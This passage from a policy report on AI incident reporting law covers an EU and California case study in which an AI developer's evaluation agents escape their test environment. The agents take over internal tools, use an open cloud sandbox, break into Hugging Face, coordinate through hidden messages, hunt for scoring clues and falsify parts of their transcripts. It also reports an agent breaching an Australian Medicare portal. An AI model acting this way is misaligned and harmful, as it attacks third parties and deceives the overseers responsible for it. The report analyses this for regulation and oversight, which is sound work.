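The figure covers faults in cloud services, so it doesn't measure how often people are the first to notice harm to patients or job applicants. It also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Still, cloud companies watch their machines closely, and their monitors missed more than a third of the known problems. In the triage case, the host's monitors would probably show a healthy service, because every request received a prompt answer. A nurse who saw a patient with chest pain near the back of the queue could notice the mistake, and should have an easy way to report it.

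More alarms aren't a complete answer, because staff have to check each one and may start to ignore them. More logging also means keeping more patient data. The Digital Omnibus requires guidance by September 2027 on monitoring products after sale. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the guidance will include a voluntary template, to leave providers free to design their own monitoring.

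The July review's main finding is that the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements is a significant gap. Sidhu and colleagues propose guidelines and a template as a starting point. They distinguish between definitions and the labels used to classify incidents. Conflicting definitions cause trouble because they determine who must report, but a database can use several sets of labels at once, such as one for causes and one for harms. The distinction is useful because governments could agree on when to report without first agreeing on how to classify every failure.

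### Small harms and interacting agents

Critics argue that reporting only serious incidents misses harms that look minor individually. Suppose 40 hospitals use the triage assistant, and the drop of 0.04 makes five patients a day at each hospital wait an extra 20 minutes. That is 200 patients a day, or 6,000 in a 30-day month. If none of them is seriously harmed, the firm doesn't have to report the delays under Article 73.

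How to count such a case is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues, because the same failure could be counted as one incident, 40 or 6,000. For prevention, recording one incident with the number of people affected seems best, because there is one fault to fix. A hospital comparing products would also want to know how many sites the failure reached.

Agents create another difficulty because several of them can cause harm together even when each follows its instructions. Suppose the triage assistant gives a patient a score of 0.68, another company's agent reads the score and assigns a distant bed, and a third company's agent sends a nurse home because the queue looks calm. The patient then gets worse and nobody notices.

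The draft guidance could cover this case, because it includes indirect causes. If the harm wouldn't have happened without a malfunction in each system, and all three systems were high-risk, all three providers might have to report. But each could truthfully write that its system had worked as intended. The investigator would need records of the messages the agents sent one another, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' existing memory systems may not keep enough information for an investigation.

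### How much companies should report

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. It favours mandatory reporting of all incidents, including near misses. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses because the same fault may cause harm the next time. If a nurse at one hospital overruled a score of 0.68 and saved a patient, a report could alert the other 39 hospitals to the fault.

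The burden on firms and authorities could be considerable. Latham & Watkins call the Commission's high-risk template extensive, given the short deadlines, and warn of large fines for failing to report. A small firm might have to hire a lawyer for each report, or report trivial events to be safe. Authorities would have to read every report. In the example above, they would receive 200 a day about one change at one host, and might overlook a more dangerous fault elsewhere. In its draft, the Commission defends a narrow trigger as a way to keep out reports that need no action.

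The reporting burden depends heavily on the form. Companies could report serious harm individually and near misses in a monthly table listing the product, the version, the type of fault and the number of cases. They would report sooner if cases rose suddenly. Under this system, the firm would report its 6,000 delayed patients in one row of the table, and the regulator could ask for details. Near misses that suggest a model is evading its developer's control are rare and potentially grave enough to justify individual reports, which California requires for some of them.

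### Connecting the reports

The hospital, the firm and the host could each report the incident accurately without anyone linking their reports. If the first company to report received an incident number and shared it with the others, an authority could group the reports and count the incident once. Incident forms could also ask for the model file's fingerprint. If a bank then reported strange credit scores from the same file, investigators could suspect the host before either customer did.

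**Duties to tell suppliers and customers.** Article 73 requires the firm to report to authorities, but not to tell the host, the developer or its 39 other hospital customers. A separate duty makes the hospital tell the firm. Other parts of the Act require some warnings to customers, for example when a provider corrects a system that breaks the rules, but the firm may need weeks to establish whether its system does. A short early notice to suppliers and customers would let the host save its logs and the other hospitals check their queues. The notice could leave out patients' details and the firm's theory of the cause. Some notices would be false alarms, so the firm should state in each one how certain it is.

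According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A single, well-known address for reporting AI incidents would have removed one obstacle, but not the company's decision to wait.

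In the EU, a single filing point could also reduce duplicate work. A cyberattack that disabled the triage assistant and exposed patients' records could require reports under the AI Act, data protection law, medical device law and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law. NIS2 alone requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. With one filing point, the company could enter the shared facts once, and the system would send each authority the parts it needs.

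The Digital Omnibus takes a small step in this direction. Some companies that build high-risk systems on their own models will report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to a national authority. The triage firm wouldn't benefit, because it uses another company's model. A central store of reports would be an attractive target for hackers, so it should hold only what the authorities need. Companies should be required to keep the detailed logs themselves.

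## The OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in: one incident across several companies and laws

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. For several days the two companies investigated the attack separately, though each had records the other needed.

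### Warnings inside OpenAI

The first signs came in May. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training began leaving one another messages that month, although nobody had meant them to communicate. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation in which agents were again exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, a software tool the tests relied on. The responders took it offline the same day, and on 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in the tool to its maker, JFrog. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the agents' messages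 were.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". A pattern is easier to see afterwards, and large companies get many alerts that come to nothing. But a team in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July had each seen part of the problem, and the people who could have kept the tests switched off didn't know everything these groups had seen.

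### Two investigations of one attack

| Date | What happened | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder but not its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI learned of it from the announcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer | Neither company knew of the connection |
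| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation | OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved, but not that they had attacked Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials | Both knew that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models | The public knew too |
| 28 July | News came out about a customer account on Modal, a cloud platform | Other companies learned more about the agents' route |
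| 26 August | OpenAI and the evaluator METR published reports | The public learned about the earlier warnings |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous AI system. The company couldn't identify the model. It had told law enforcement, was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026).

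On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face whether its data was safe, while Hugging Face suspected a company much like OpenAI. The two companies made the connection three days later, almost by accident, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already done so because someone had used them in the attack (Willison, 2026).

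OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public quickly once it understood what had happened. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model the next day. But its first statement referred only to "third-party software", and Artifactory's name came out a week later. Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog confirmed it had fixed the flaw. Waiting for a fix before naming a product is normal practice, since an announcement can help other attackers. During that week, though, other companies using Artifactory couldn't tell from OpenAI's statement that it concerned them.

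### The cloud platform and its customer

Hugging Face had said the attacker worked from an insecure sandbox (an isolated space for running code) on another company's machines, but didn't name the company. On 28 July, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the sandbox belonged to a Modal customer, who had left it open so that anyone on the internet could run code in it. "Modal's platform wasn't compromised," Bubna said, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

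Modal didn't identify the customer. The sandbox was associated with CyberGym, a set of hacking tests that Berkeley researchers developed. One of them, Jingxuan He, said he didn't know who had set up the sandbox. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. It didn't name the services but said it would keep notifying their owners directly.

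| Company | What it could see | Whom it had to tell under AI reporting laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the developer | Its agents' actions and its own network, but not Hugging Face's records | Arguably the EU's AI Office, and probably no one in California |
| JFrog, the software maker | The flaws OpenAI reported, but not events on OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory | No one |
| Modal, the cloud platform | Its own systems and its customer's account | No one |
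| Modal's customer | Activity in its sandbox, if it was watching | No one |
| Hugging Face, the victim | The intruder's actions and the stolen credentials, but not whose agents they were | No one, though data-breach laws may apply if customers' data was affected |

The AI reporting laws apply only to the developer, which in this case took longer than the victim to realise there had been an attack. Companies can also have duties under contracts and cybersecurity law. Modal's statement resembles the clean audit reports of companies whose controls don't fit together. Modal's platform may have worked as designed, yet it gave the agents a base from which to attack someone else.

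### What METR could and couldn't investigate

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI scored the test, and less for the answers.

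METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Although OpenAI was cooperating, its first selection left out most of the agents, so investigators should ask how a company chose its evidence.

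The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI, about the models, their instructions, their reasoning and their actions. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when. The history of warnings from May to early July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own report, which METR hadn't seen before publication and didn't check.

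METR has said investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, METR read transcripts and spoke in some depth to nine researchers, but couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. That was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented METR from testing how the model would behave in a similar situation.

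OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. This disclosure makes the report more credible, but it also shows why an investigator who needs an invitation isn't fully independent.

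### Whether the EU AI Act required a report

In their October analysis for the website Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the break-in was reportable under the EU AI Act, and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the Commission's AI Office. They warn that similar events in future may not be reportable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required a report even this time.

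Unreleased models are one likely gap in the EU AI Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that developers' duties begin when they put a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

The break-in involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in July, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype carried out most of the break-in, and if it had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not disclosing it. This is a serious weakness in the law, because developers often test their most capable models before release and with some safeguards switched off.

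OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, called "RubyGems", to the AI Office, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The spokesperson said the office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Informal contact may give the office what it needs, but it leaves no standard record to compare with other incidents.

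By late August, the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and dozens of other developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the office had judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

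### The verdict in California

California's SB 53 probably didn't require a report of the break-in. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) check the break-in against the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception and applies only if the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

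KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure that the exclusion applies, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better than KQED's.

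In July, there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified passages, all small. That makes it easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI. The hardest part is still to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

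Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state took the narrower view and considered the attack below the threshold for reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law doesn't aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair principle, but this incident was unusual, and a regulator could have learned a great deal from it. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap.

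A mandatory report might not have contained much anyway, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures, even if nobody was harmed. If a full report would interfere with the emergency response, they suggest a brief notice first and the details later. OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

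OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state is suing over an event that it believes OpenAI didn't have to report. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, but it is slow and gives other developers a reason to be careful about what they disclose voluntarily.

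### When safeguards block the victim

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the analysis required submitting many real attack commands. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours, and says this would normally take days.

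METR had a similar problem inside OpenAI when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts. The model's safeguards interfered until OpenAI switched them off for METR. Hugging Face had no such arrangement during the attack, but OpenAI has since accepted the company into a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

An investigator who relies on a proprietary model therefore needs the vendor's permission, possibly during a weekend emergency. The vendor may also turn out to be involved in the incident. Hugging Face didn't say which commercial models it had tried, and at the time it didn't know whose model was attacking it. It could have sent its evidence, including live credentials, to the company whose agents had broken in. When it used GLM-5.2, none of that material left its own systems.

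METR had a related problem, because one of the models under investigation was also helping to investigate. The team saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out. They also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check.

Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident happens, companies choose and test a model they can run themselves. It doesn't argue against safeguards on commercial models, which presumably stop some real attackers. The recommendation is good advice for companies with suitable hardware. It also helps later investigators, who can rerun the analysis on the same weights, whereas a vendor can change or withdraw a hosted model. Smaller companies could arrange trusted access with a vendor in advance, and should have a second vendor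 in case the first is implicated.

### The Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, which discovered its own break-in, the Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it about another one. An OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

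Fischer and Presta put OpenAI's delay in telling the government at a month, so much of that time seems to have passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. Even so, OpenAI was quicker to tell Hugging Face, sharing its suspicions on the day it found the evidence. By then, it was already in contact with Hugging Face's security staff and the attack was public. Companies are likely to be slower when nobody outside knows there is anything to report, which is when the victim most needs to hear from them.

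### What a notification chain would have changed

Suppose every company had to send a short notice within 24 hours of finding that its AI had entered someone else's system, or that someone else's AI had entered its own. The notice would go to the other company if known, to the suppliers involved and to a public authority. It would include technical details, such as account names and server addresses, that the recipients could look for in their own records.

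This could have saved about three days at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and one of the outside accounts the agents used. If Hugging Face had found these by 17 July and shared them when OpenAI got in touch, the companies could have made the connection that day. OpenAI might then have stopped the evaluation before 19 July, when agents went much further into its own systems.

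Modal and its customer could have helped even earlier. The agents were using the customer's sandbox by 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face. A warning from either company might have led to the agents losing access to the sandbox, but the customer had left it open to the whole internet, so it probably wasn't watching it closely. The agents were also using other services and could have moved to those.

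An authority that received the notices could have warned others. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Some American state laws restrict what states may pass on.

Notices between companies would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know about it until a week after it ended. The best chance of preventing it came on 6 July, when OpenAI was deciding whether to restart its tests. The leaders making that decision needed to hear what the team had seen in May and what the on-call staff had found in June. A reporting law can encourage companies to keep better internal records, but it can't ensure that departments read each other's records.

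Under a 24-hour reporting rule, the Australian government would probably have learned of the breach in August instead of September. It could then have saved its logs and checked its other portals a month sooner. The breach would still have gone unreported for much of the Australian winter because OpenAI hadn't detected it yet. Finding it in June would have required closer monitoring of the agent by OpenAI or of the portal by its operators.
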